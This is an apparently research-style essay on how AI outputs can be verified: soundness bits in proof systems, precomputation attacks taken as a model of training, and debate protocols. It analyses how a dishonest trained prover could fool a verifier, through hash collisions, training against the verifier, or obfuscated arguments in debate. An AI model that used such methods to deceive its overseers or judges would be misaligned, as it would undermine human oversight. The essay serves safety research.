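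With 2^30 (about a billion) blocks and 256-bit hashes, the root takes 32 bytes and the neighbouring hashes for one block take 960 bytes. Suppose one check reads three blocks and catches a false proof at least half the time. Then 128 checks reduce the error to 2^−128 and require about 370 kilobytes of hashes.

A prover that has two different blocks with the same hash can show whichever one suits the question, and the root matches either way. A collision higher in the tree serves the same purpose. Collisions exist, and a prover with unlimited computation would find them, so soundness is only computational. If the verifier draws a random hash key at the start, collisions stored beforehand are useless.

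For a trained prover, this limit covers the budgets for training, inference and repeated attempts together, because all three are computation. Suppose a training run uses 10^27 operations, about 2^90, and each one computes a 256-bit hash. By the birthday estimate, the chance of finding a collision is about 2^180/2^257 = 2^−77. The network's weights are therefore very unlikely to contain one, unless training uncovered a weakness in the hash function.

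Micali removed the interaction by having the prover hash the root to obtain the positions that the verifier would otherwise choose at random, a technique now known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later. The analysis treats the hash function's outputs as random, which is an idealisation for any real function.

A dishonest prover can make repeated attempts much more easily in Micali's version than in a live conversation, where each failed attempt takes up the verifier's time and may alert it. The prover can alter a block, compute the new root, see which positions it leads to and try again, all in private. An error of 2^−40 is low enough for a live conversation, but a computer making a billion private attempts a second would need about 18 minutes to succeed. Designers therefore ask for errors near 2^−100 or 2^−128. They can also add "grinding", a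 puzzle that a dishonest prover must solve for every attempt but an honest prover solves only once. A puzzle of 2^20 hash computations adds about 20 bits of security.

### How deployed systems count bits

According to eth-act's documentation on proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain, each system in practical use has at its core an interactive proof with statistical soundness, to which its designers add commitments and the Fiat–Shamir transform. The total soundness error is then a sum of statistical and computational terms.

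Liang and colleagues give the example of certifying one run of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their system combines 1,926 separate arguments, each with a statistical error below 2^−220, which keeps the combined statistical error below 2^−209. The commitments rely on the difficulty of the discrete-logarithm problem, the problem of finding the exponent that produced a given element of a large group. Liang and colleagues assume an error of about 2^−128 for each of two computational terms, and these account for nearly all of the total error of about 2^−127, or 127 bits of security.

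The figure of 2^−128 does not specify how long the attacker runs. General-purpose attacks on discrete logarithms succeed with probability about t²/2^255 after t group operations, which equals 2^−128 when t is about 2^63.5. The wealthy attacker that Boneh and Shoup imagine has about 2^73 processor cycles. If each cycle completed one group operation, that attacker would succeed with probability about 2^−109, which is still negligible. Breaking the commitments with near certainty takes about 2^128 operations. The "127 bits" figure describes the work for this full break, and the chance that a smaller budget succeeds must be calculated separately.

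### Conjectured and proven bits in 2025 and 2026

Most deployed proof systems that rely on hash functions use Reed–Solomon codes, which turn data into the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. The verifier has to check that the tables behind a hash-tree root are close to such polynomials. To save work, it tests one random combination of the tables instead of each table separately. A "proximity gap" theorem justifies this by showing that if the random combination is close to a low-degree polynomial with more than a tiny probability, the individual tables are close too.

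The number of bits each query contributes depends on the distance up to which the theorem holds. Suppose the coded table is four times as long as the data, a rate of R = 1/4. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) describes proven gaps up to the "Johnson radius", 1 − √R, which here means errors in up to half of the table's positions. A random query then misses the errors with probability 1/2 and contributes one bit. If the gap held up to 1 − R, as conjectured, errors could fill three quarters of the positions, and a query would miss them with probability 1/4 and contribute two bits. By this count, the same 64-query system has 64 bits under the theorem and 128 under the conjecture.

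Ethereum's developers want to use such proofs so that computers on the network can check a block of transactions without repeating them. In July, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a security target of 128 bits, with 100 acceptable in the first months. In December, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that researchers had disproved conjectures that many systems relied on for their security targets. According to ETHPanda's Chinese translation of that post, *zkEVM 竞速结束*, an advertised 100 bits might really be 80.

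Those 20 bits can decide whether an attack is feasible. If each attempt takes a thousand operations, the 10^27 operations of a very large training run allow about 2^80 attempts. That many attempts would probably produce a forgery against 80 bits of security, but would have only about a one-in-a-million chance against 100 bits. The change came from new mathematics alone, not from a faster computer or a broken hash function.

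The podcast Zero Knowledge gives a milder account, in which the new results slightly reduce the conjectured security. Both accounts may be right, since the loss depends on how close to the limit a system's designers had assumed the gap would hold. Weaker conjectures could still be true, and the Ethereum Foundation has offered $1 million in prizes for settling them, according to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026).

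Other results have raised the proven figures. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves a gap up to 1 − R, but for a variant of the code. *Affine Combiners* changes how the verifier combines the tables. The classical bound for a table of length N over a field of size q has an error of N/q, which often lowers security by 20 to 30 bits. The new method reduces the error to about 1/q. For N = 2^24 and q = 2^128, that would raise the proven security from 104 bits to about 128.

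*zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) lists milestones of 100 bits of provable security by May 2026 and 128 by December. The May milestone allows proofs of 600 KiB, twice the limit of July 2025, which gives some idea of how much larger proofs become when their security doesn't depend on the conjectures. In August, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) still wrote that deployed systems had their full 128 bits of security only if the conjectures were true.

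### Claims that depend on human judgement

The results so far require a claim that a computer could in principle settle. But whether a long contract is acceptable depends on a lawyer's judgement, which nobody has a formula for. Complexity theorists model this judgement as an oracle, a black box that the parties can question but not inspect. A theorem "relativises" if it stays true when everyone has access to an arbitrary oracle.

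Sum-check does not relativise. At the end, the verifier needs the value of g at a random field point, and if g includes the lawyer's judgement, someone has to evaluate that judgement at that point. The lawyer can assess clause 12 or clause 13, but not the extra points that the field adds between them. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Debate meets this requirement by adding a second, opposing prover.

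In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what is possible with one prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no relativising interactive proof works for all computations. The intuition is that a result may depend on every answer. Suppose a computation makes 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no queries and outputs whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the output, and a verifier that checks 100 answers at random misses the false one 99% of the time.

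Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation or the oracle. Their first condition requires the computation to be robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction r of the answers are wrong. Correct answers to later questions do not count as errors, even if an early wrong answer changed which questions were asked.

Their most efficient protocol for robust computations builds on Kilian's. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over this list. It then uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list that matches the root and leads to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/r random entries and itself asks the oracle those questions, which means 200 questions for r = 1%. If at most 1% of the recorded answers are false, robustness guarantees that the output is correct. If more are false,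 all 200 checks pass with probability at most 0.99^200, about 13%. Reducing this probability to one in a million takes about 1,380 questions.

The prover's compute matters only for breaking the hash tree or Kilian's protocol. It does not help against the random selection of entries. Each new attempt requires the verifier to collect another 200 human answers, so the verifier can easily limit the number of attempts.

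### What the verifier saves

Chen and colleagues also give protocols with statistical soundness, which have error 2^−σ. In the table below, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, and D is the computation's depth (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps). Questions may come in d levels, each depending on answers from earlier levels. All entries omit constants and minor factors.

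| Condition | Soundness | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | statistical | σ(rℓD + 1/r + n) | σ/r | D |
| Robust, d levels of questions | statistical | σd(rℓD + 1/r + n) | σd/r | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | computational | 1/r + n | 1/r | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | logarithmic |

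Accepting computational soundness removes the term rℓD. For ℓ = 10,000 questions, a depth of D = 1,000 and r = 1%, this term is 100,000, while 1/r is 100. Accepting computational soundness also reduces the number of rounds from roughly a thousand to a constant.

The computational protocol saves less human effort than it appears to in the table. For robust computations, it has an error of up to 1/2, and reducing that to 2^−σ also multiplies its number of questions by about σ. So when questions don't depend on earlier answers, both kinds of soundness need about the same number of human judgements. With ten levels of dependent questions, the statistical protocol needs about ten times as many as the computational one.

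Part of the difference comes from how the prover commits itself. When there are several levels of questions, the statistical protocol uses a checksum that no two lists close to the true one can share. Even an unlimited prover can't get around this, but the checksum has to be long. For 10,000 questions of 1,000 bits each and r = 1%, the formula that Chen and colleagues suggest gives about 660 kilobytes, more than half the size of the list. A hash root takes only 32 bytes, but a hash that short must have collisions, so it binds only a prover that cannot find them.

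### How demanding the two conditions are

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human answers contain errors anyway. But their own example, a contract in which every passage must be correct, is not robust, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority, but repetition alone is not enough here. With 1,000 passages and five judges for each, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the verdict. The computation tolerates only two wrong answers, so r is 0.04% and 2/r is 5,000, which is the total number of questions in the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of when redundancy produces robustness.

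The protocol also treats the oracle as a fixed function. If a lawyer answers 1% of questions differently when asked again, an honest prover passes all 200 checks only about 13% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but that would also make cheating easier, and the analysis would have to account for it.

The other condition drops robustness and requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random field point. If any answer is wrong, the answer polynomial and the oracle's output agree at no more than S × k points, where S is the size of the computation and k is the oracle's degree. With S = 10^9, k = 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, wrong answers pass this check with probability about 2^−88.

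A single question is then enough, but it is about a field point, so a human judge cannot answer it. A database can meet the condition because a standard method extends any table of values to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts still has to evaluate that polynomial, which for an ordinary database can mean reading every entry.

Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in experiments. They also note that even with a well-behaved oracle, the verifier needs a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. No such description exists for a task that nobody knows how to do. A description can also be incomplete. If a contract review procedure doesn't check for a termination clause, a prover can correctly prove that a contract without one passes the review. A network trained for acceptance may learn to produce such contracts,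 and neither kind of soundness prevents this, because the claim it proves is true.

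## Precomputed attacks as a model of training

The developers of a trained prover do most of the computing before it receives any claims. Cryptanalysts have studied attackers who work this way since 1980. Such an attacker does a large computation once, stores the result and then uses it to attack many targets with little further computation for each. Formulas relate the initial computation, the storage and the computation per target, which makes these attacks a natural first model of training.

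### Hellman's time-memory trade-off

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys and an attacker sees the encryption of a message he knows. He can try all N keys, which takes N operations and almost no memory. Or he can encrypt the message under every key in advance and sort the results. Finding a key then takes one lookup, but the table has N entries. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method between these extremes.

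The method uses a function f that turns one key into another by encrypting a fixed message under it and cutting the result to key length. The function is easy to compute and, if the cipher is good, hard to reverse. The attacker picks a starting key, applies f repeatedly, and stores only the first and last keys of the chain.

In a toy version, the keys are the numbers from 0 to 96 and f(k) = k² + 1 modulo 97. The chain that starts at 6 runs 6, 37, 12, 48, 74, and the attacker stores only 6 and 74. Later he sees the value 48, which f has produced from an unknown key. No stored chain ends in 48, so he applies f once more and gets 74, the end of the stored chain. He recomputes that chain from 6 and finds 12 just before 48, so 12 is a candidate for the key. But f also sends 85 to 48, so he tests 12 on another message to check that it isn't a false alarm.

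A table of m chains, each t keys long, covers at most mt keys. It can't grow indefinitely, because two chains that meet follow the same path from then on, and the second one wastes its storage. A new chain of t keys meets the mt keys already in the table about mt²/N times on average, so Hellman stops at mt² = N, where about 80% of the keys in the table are still distinct. Each table then covers only about one key in t. The attacker therefore builds t tables, each with a slightly different f, and searches them one after another. In total he stores M = mt pairs of keys and needs T = t² operations per attack, which gives

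T × M² = N².

For a cipher with N = 10^12 keys, the options look like this:

| Method | Chains per table (m) | Chain length and number of tables (t) | Stored entries (M) | Operations per attack (T) | Operations beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every key | – | – | 1 | 10^12 | none |
| Few long chains | 10^2 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Balanced | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^8 | 10^12 |
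| Many short chains | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| Store every key | – | – | 10^12 | 1 | 10^12 |

Ten times the memory reduces the time per attack a hundredfold. But the precomputation always takes about N operations, so finding the first key takes at least as much work as an exhaustive search. The attacker saves work only if he has many keys to find.

Hellman designed a machine of this kind for DES, which has about 7 × 10^16 keys. Its parts, including 10,000 encryption chips and 10,000 magnetic tapes, would have cost about $4 million. The precomputation would have used all the chips for 1.1 years. After that, the machine would have found 100 keys a day at roughly $10 each, compared with about $5,000 each by exhaustive search. He tested the theory on a version of DES reduced to 10-bit keys. Twenty tables covered 81.3% of the keys, compared with the 80.7% predicted from the coverage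 of the individual tables.

In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin later halved the number of calculations in the attack. The computer-security project Openwall quotes his 2003 result that, with 1.4 gigabytes of tables, he could recover 99.9% of alphanumeric Windows passwords from their hashes in 13.6 seconds. There are about 2^37 such passwords.

The standard defence is to add something random that the attacker could not have known during the precomputation. Hellman recommended starting each encrypted conversation with a random block that affects everything after it. Password systems hash each password together with its own random string, called a salt. A table built without the right salt is useless, and a large salt has too many possible values for an attacker to build a table for each.

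### Discrete logarithms with a table

Public-key systems allow a stronger version of this attack. The points on an elliptic curve form a group under a rule for adding them. A base point P is public, and a user publishes Q = kP, the sum of k copies of P. The user's secret key is the number k, called the discrete logarithm of Q. In a well-chosen group with about 2^256 elements, such as the standard curve P-256, the best known method for finding k without a table takes about 2^128 additions.

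That method takes walks through the group. At each step, a fixed rule determines from the current point which of a few prepared multiples of P to add next. Two walks that reach the same point therefore stay together from then on. Such merging wasted storage in Hellman's tables, but this method relies on it. Each walk ends at the first "distinguished" point, for example one whose coordinate ends in a certain number of zeros. In the precomputation, the attacker starts walks at known multiples of P and stores their endpoints with their logarithms. To attack Q, he starts a walk at Q plus a known multiple of P. If it merges with a precomputed walk, it ends at a stored point, and he finds k by subtracting the total multiple of P added to Q from that point's logarithm.

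*Computing small discrete logarithms faster* (Bernstein and Lange, 2012) reports measurements of discrete-logarithm attacks that use a precomputed table of ℓ^(1/3) entries for a group with ℓ elements. The precomputation takes 1.24 × ℓ^(2/3) group operations, and each attack then takes 1.77 × ℓ^(1/3) on average. If the same constants hold at ℓ = 2^256, the precomputation takes about 2^171 group operations and produces a table of about 2^85 entries, and each attack takes about 2^86 operations on average.

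Nobody can run the attack at that size, but the same paper gives results for a 48-bit group. The precomputation took about 5.3 billion multiplications and produced a table of 65,536 entries. Each logarithm then took 115,729 multiplications on average, compared with about 21 million for the standard method. After about 255 logarithms, the table has saved more multiplications than it took to build.

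Theorists have also proved a limit on how much any stored information can help. *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff* (Rotem and Segev, 2022) cites a 2018 theorem by Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan. In a group of prime order N, an attacker who stores advice of size S and then takes T steps succeeds with probability at most about S × T²/N, up to logarithmic factors. With N = 2^256 and S = T = 2^85, this bound is about 1/2, so the known attack is close to the best possible.

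The theorem applies to generic algorithms, which use only the group operation and would work in any group of that size. It puts no limit on the precomputation. Earlier algorithms that reached the bound assumed random hash functions that took no memory to store and no time to evaluate. Rotem and Segev replaced them with explicit functions, counted that memory and time, and still reached the bound up to logarithmic factors.

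### The objection to free precomputation

Under the standard concrete definition, an attacker can break P-256 in about 2^86 steps, because the 2^171 steps of precomputation do not count. Bernstein and Lange use attacks of this kind to argue that the usual conjectures of 128-bit security are false as stated. By the same measure, Hellman's method breaks AES with 128-bit keys in about 2^86 steps, and RSA with 3,072-bit keys can be broken in about 2^125. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about, because finding and running any of these attacks would take far more computation than the conventional attack.

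Keeping the standard definition and treating its lower figures as a cautious estimate can lead users to the wrong choice, because, as Bernstein and Lange point out, the distortion differs from system to system. For example, a system whose best attack takes 2^60 steps to run but 2^300 steps to find is safer than one with a ready-made attack of 2^70 steps, yet the standard definition rates it as less secure. They also work through a signature scheme with two key sizes that share a computing budget. A user who trusts the standard definition enlarges one to stop an attack that nobody can prepare, has to shrink the other to stay within the budget, and ends up several bits less secure.

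Spreading the precomputation over many targets does not always make it worthwhile either. For P-256, dividing it among 2^40 keys (about a trillion) still leaves about 2^130 steps per key, which is more than breaking each key from scratch would take.

Bernstein and Lange consider several repairs. Counting logic gates instead of machine steps does not help, because these attacks can collect their table lookups and process them in large batches. Requiring a single attack to work against a whole family of systems would exclude the precomputation, but it would leave AES and P-256 themselves without a definition, as with SHA-1. They also doubt that cryptographers can rely on Rogaway's explicit reductions instead of a definition. Nobody has defined "explicit" in a way that admits the usual proofs and rules out trivial ones.

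They recommend two other changes. The first is to measure an attack by the area of the chip that runs it, multiplied by its running time. A table of 2^85 entries takes up an enormous area, and processors filling the same area could search for the key directly. By this measure, the precomputed attack on P-256 has no advantage over the ordinary one, apart from small constants.

Their second change, constructivity, comes closest to describing training. They consider a small program B that prints a larger program A, which then attacks the system. The definition limits the size of B and the resources used to run B and A, and takes the highest probability that A succeeds within those limits. For a trained prover, B is the training program, A is the network with its weights, and the two resource limits are the training compute and the inference compute. The probability also covers B's random choices,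 such as the starting weights. With a separate cap on the number of attempts against the verifier, the definition covers all three of a prover's budgets.

Two difficulties remain when the definition is applied to networks, and the first is the size of B. Bernstein and Lange have in mind programs of perhaps a megabyte, but a training program also needs data. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes, while a trillion 8-bit weights take up one terabyte. If the data count towards the size of B, the limit has to be large enough that B could simply contain the finished weights. To avoid this, the definition would have to treat the data as a public resource that every attacker can read.

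The other difficulty is that B can contain a short attack without any training, such as the stored two-kilobyte argument that fools a fixed verifier. Bernstein and Lange concede the same problem for hash functions. Their definition seems meaningful for outputs of about a megabyte, but not for the 512 bits of SHA-512. For a verifier that reads at most a few pages, constructivity therefore limits only attacks that need a lot of stored information, such as those by a prover that must argue for any false claim it is given.

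### A training run in powers of two

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 (2^88.7) operations to train Grok 4, a language model it released in July 2025. Later runs may well be larger, but ten times as much computation would add only 3.3 to the exponent of 2.

The weights correspond to the advice. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights stores 8 × 10^12 bits, or about 2^43, which happens to be almost exactly the capacity of the 10,000 tapes in Hellman's machine.

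The cost of one run of the network depends on its active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

A prover with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 operations, or 2^50.8, to read and write a total of 10,000 tokens. For a million tokens, it needs about 2^57.5. These counts omit the operations needed to relate distant tokens to each other, which increase with the length of the text.

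| | Hellman's DES machine | P-256 with a table | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation beforehand | 2^56 encryptions | 2^171 group operations | 2^88.7 floating-point operations |
| Stored result | 2^43 bits | 2^85 table entries | 2^43 bits |
| Computation per attack | 2^40 encryptions | 2^86 group operations | 2^51 floating-point operations |

Suppose that every operation of the training run performed a whole group operation, and that the attacker stored a discrete-logarithm table as large as the weights, with 2^35 entries of 256 bits each. In a group with ℓ elements, a table of S entries takes about √(ℓS) steps to build, so the training budget would suffice for a group of about 142 bits. Each attack would then take √(ℓ/S), or about 2^54, steps, compared with 2^71 without the table. The budget is far too small for P-256, whose precomputation would take about 2^82 times as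 much computation as the training run.

Even this comparison overstates what the training budget could break, because a group operation or a hash evaluation takes more work than a floating-point operation. Training chips are built to multiply matrices of short, low-precision numbers. Each step of SHA-1 takes several operations on 32-bit words, and adding two points on a curve requires multiplying numbers hundreds of bits long. If a group operation takes about a thousand floating-point operations, or 2^10, the training budget equals 2^78.7 group operations, and the largest group within reach drops from 142 bits to 122.

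A more basic reason for caution is that nobody knows how much a training operation adds to a prover's chance of fooling a verifier, whereas every step of the precomputation in a discrete-logarithm attack adds a known amount to the chance of success. The figure 2^88.7 describes the size of the effort. It cannot be subtracted from a verifier's bits of security, because nobody has established how many bits of security a trained verifier has.

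A better guarantee might resemble the theorem of Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan. Under that theorem, a generic attack with 2^43 bits of advice and 2^51 steps solves a random discrete logarithm in a 256-bit group with probability at most about 2^(43 + 102 − 256) = 2^−111, however long the attacker spent choosing the advice. A similar theorem for verifiers would hold regardless of training compute. A developer would need to limit only the prover's size and its computation per argument, both of which the developer can measure. Proving such a theorem would require knowing how the verifier's errors are distributed among the arguments it can read, and nobody knows this for a trained network.

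### Exchange rates between training and inference

In the discrete-logarithm attack, the work of precomputation multiplied by the work of one attack is about ℓ, since √(ℓS) × √(ℓ/S) = ℓ. Ten times as much precomputation therefore reduces the work of each attack to a tenth, provided that the table grows a hundredfold.

If the table can't grow, extra precomputation saves much less work during the attack. Bernstein and Lange compared two ways to fill a table fixed at 1,024 entries. One kept the first endpoints found, and the other collected eight times as many and kept those that the most walks had reached. The second method took about 27 times as much precomputation and reduced the computation for each attack by only 26%. A developer who trains a network for longer without adding weights is in a similar position, although the returns may not diminish at the same rate.

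For neural networks, researchers have to measure the rate. Jones made an early measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training many networks to play the board game Hex and letting each of them search through possible continuations before it moved. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search, until there was no search left to cut. That is slightly better than the rate for discrete logarithms.

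A more recent estimate for language models is much less favourable to training. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. One plots accuracy on mathematics problems against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used per answer. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, ten times the training replaces only about three times the inference. The estimate is based on one model and one kind of problem, and it leaves out pretraining, the earlier, more general stage in which the network learns to predict text.

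The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect a verifier by capping the prover's inference compute. If the cap is a thousandth of what the prover used before, an adversary needs 1,000 times as much training compute to make up for it at the discrete-logarithm rate, about 360 times as much at Jones's rate, and a million times as much at Ord's. For an adversary that starts from 5 × 10^26 training operations, even the smallest of these increases would require about 2 × 10^29. A cap on inference could therefore be a serious obstacle for an adversary whose training is already near the limit of what anyone can afford, but much less of one for an adversary that starts with a small model.

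All of this assumes that the rates carry over from playing Hex and solving mathematics problems to fooling a verifier, which neither study tested. Better training could make a prover more persuasive on false claims, or mainly help it find correct arguments for true ones.

### Where training differs from building a table

A cryptanalyst knows what a precomputation will produce before starting it. Hellman, for example, could predict the coverage of his tables to within a percentage point. There is no comparable forecast for gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Gradient descent also finds only some of the advice that exists.

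Bernstein and Lange describe an attack on AES for which good advice almost certainly exists but cannot feasibly be found. The attacker takes two blocks of cipher output, appends a fixed string s, which serves as the advice, hashes the result and looks at a single bit. For a typical s, this bit distinguishes AES from a random permutation with an advantage of very roughly 2^−64. Among all 192-bit strings, there is almost certainly one that raises the advantage to about 2^−61. Finding it by the best known method would require trying about 2^189 strings and computing 2^128 hashes for each, which is beyond any conceivable computation.

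The same could be true of a prover's weights. If so, the best possible network of a given size is far more dangerous than any that training will produce, and a developer doesn't need a guarantee against all networks of that size. But the AES example is only limited reassurance, because the quality of s there is essentially random, so no string gives a hint about where to find a better one. Gradient descent works because small changes to the weights usually do give such hints. A neural network verifier may provide them too, particularly if the adversary has a copy of it.

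A second difference is that pretraining is less specialized than Hellman's precomputation. Each of Hellman's tables works for any key, but only for one fixed message. He suggested a table for a run of eight blanks, which is common in ordinary text, and separate tables for targets such as "Login:". Pretraining isn't aimed at any particular verifier, yet it helps against all of them, because a prover that already writes fluent arguments has less to learn about what convinces a given verifier.

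It is therefore unclear how much of the 2^88.7 to count against a given verifier. If 1% of the run was training against the verifier itself, counting only that part gives 2^82. The 6.6-bit difference is small by cryptographic standards. Pretraining probably matters more because it reduces the number of attempts needed to find an error, since the prover starts with a good idea of what a verifier will accept.

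The benefit of general preparation also depends on how much the targets have in common. All users of P-256 share one curve, so an attacker can use a single table against every key, which reduces the work of an attack from 2^128 to 2^86. In RSA, each user has a different number to factor. An attacker can prepare a large collection of useful number pairs for any key of the right size, but still has to do most of the work separately for each key, so the work of an attack falls only to about 2^125. A verifier that accepts a certain style of argument whatever the claim resembles P-256, and training against it would help much more than training against a verifier whose errors are unrelated, which resembles RSA.

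Reuse also makes the precomputation easier to amortise. For P-256, spreading it over a trillion keys still left an impractical amount of computation per key. Training the language model takes as many operations as 2.5 × 10^11 runs of 2 × 10^15 operations each. If the model produces a billion such answers a day, then after about eight months training accounts for less than half of the computation per answer. The developer has usually paid for the training anyway, to sell a useful product. An adversary who obtains the model gets the precomputation with almost no extra work, much as the standard definitions assume.

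A trained prover can also move from one target to another, unlike a table. Switching from P-256 to a different curve makes the whole table useless, and the attacker has to repeat all 2^171 steps. Retraining a verifier sets the adversary back much less. If 1% of the prover's training was specific to the old verifier, the adversary needs at most about 5 × 10^24 operations for each replacement, instead of 5 × 10^26.

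## Debate between bounded provers: what comparable compute costs in numbers

A debate adds a second prover that tries to refute the first. The judge then has to settle only the point on which they disagree, which helps when the judge is a person with little time. But the opponent has to find the flaw in a false argument before pointing it out, so whether debate works depends on how much the opponent can compute. Researchers have revised their assumptions about the compute it needs several times since the first proposal, and the later versions include a formula for the required amount.

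### Unlimited debaters and obfuscated arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 and put no limit on either debater's computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol of this kind. The first debater claims that a computation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The opponent names the half that contains an error. They repeat this on that half until a single step remains, which the judge checks. A debate about a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one about 2^1000 steps, more than anyone could ever run, takes only 1,000.

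To name the correct half, however, the opponent has to work out what the memory actually contains at the midpoint. For a computation of 2^1000 steps, that means running 2^999 steps, which is possible for a debater with unlimited compute but not for a neural network.

Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a liar can exploit this gap with little compute by making what she called an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues retell her example about prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). The first debater claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent picks an interval, the first debater divides that one too, and so on.

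Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without revealing a factor, so both know that one of the claims is false. The opponent would have to factor the number to pick the right interval, and nobody can factor a number this large. If the opponent picks a wrong interval, the debate continues about a true claim and the liar wins. Limiting both debaters to polynomial time doesn't help, because the liar needs hardly any time and the honest opponent needs far more than it has. The problem isn't confined to number theory, since Barnes also encountered such arguments in experiments with human debaters.

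### Writing out the whole argument

The method in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. The first debater writes out all T steps of the computation. The opponent runs the computation once itself, compares the two versions, and names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater in either role needs about T log T time, which is why the paper calls the method doubly efficient.

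The polynomial time limit in this definition applies only to the honest debater. A dishonest debater loses however long it computes, so the soundness error is zero in the deterministic version, where the human always gives the same answer to the same question. This guarantee requires someone to write down the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of it works.

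People do not always give the same answer, so the paper also treats the judge as a source of random answers, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. At every step, the first debater states this probability, and the two debaters jointly draw a random number that decides the answer, so that neither can control it. The opponent can stop the debate to dispute a stated probability. The judge then asks people the question many times and compares the frequency of "yes" with that probability.

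The number of repetitions depends on a constant K, which limits how sensitive the computation is. If no answer's probability changes by more than x, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kx. An honest debater needs O(K² log T) samples for each step. In the proof, m = 150K, the debater draws 192m² ln(100T) samples per step, and the judge draws 192m² ln 100 samples if there is an objection.

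For K = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 50 million samples per step for the debater, or 5 × 10^10 for the whole computation. The debater can draw these from its own predictions of what people would answer. The judge needs about 20 million samples for a single disputed step, and these have to come from people. This number of human judgements is "constant" in the theorem because it does not grow with T.

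Nobody tuned these constants. A sharper standard inequality would reduce both numbers sixfold, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But the sample must be large in any case, because measuring a frequency to within 1/1,200, the margin the proof uses for K = 1, takes hundreds of thousands of samples. One debate with this many samples brings the soundness error down only to 2/5, and reducing it to one in a million takes several hundred repetitions.

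### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion but changes the opponent's task. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover has to find an error in those probabilities.

The parties agree in advance on the number of rounds d, the number of subclaims q into which the prover divides each claim, a rule that derives the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims, and a stability parameter ρ, explained below. The prover first answers the question with yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw with this probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1). Each of the d rounds then has five steps:

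1. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it receives the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability, times the stake for this round. If it said "too high", it receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
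5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The estimator's probability for it carries over.

After the last round, a person judges the one remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random verdict. The game is zero-sum between the prover and the estimator. The stake is 1/ρ^d in the first round and is multiplied by ρ after each round. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, the initial reward is 1/2,048, the first round is worth 1/1,024, and the final human judgement is worth 1.

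Suppose a dishonest prover offers five subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator gives each a probability of 80%. Because the prover can't locate the false subclaim either, whichever one it picks will be true 80% of the time, so it can't expect to gain by betting against these odds. In the older protocol, the dishonest prover would usually have won at this point.

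### Stability, and the error in the first version

Vagueness of this kind could also defeat a correct argument. Suppose a claim holds only if all five of its subclaims hold, and all five do. The estimator could assign probability 1 to exactly one subclaim being false, with each equally likely to be false. Its probability for each subclaim would then be 80%, only 20 percentage points too low, but its probability for the claim would be zero.

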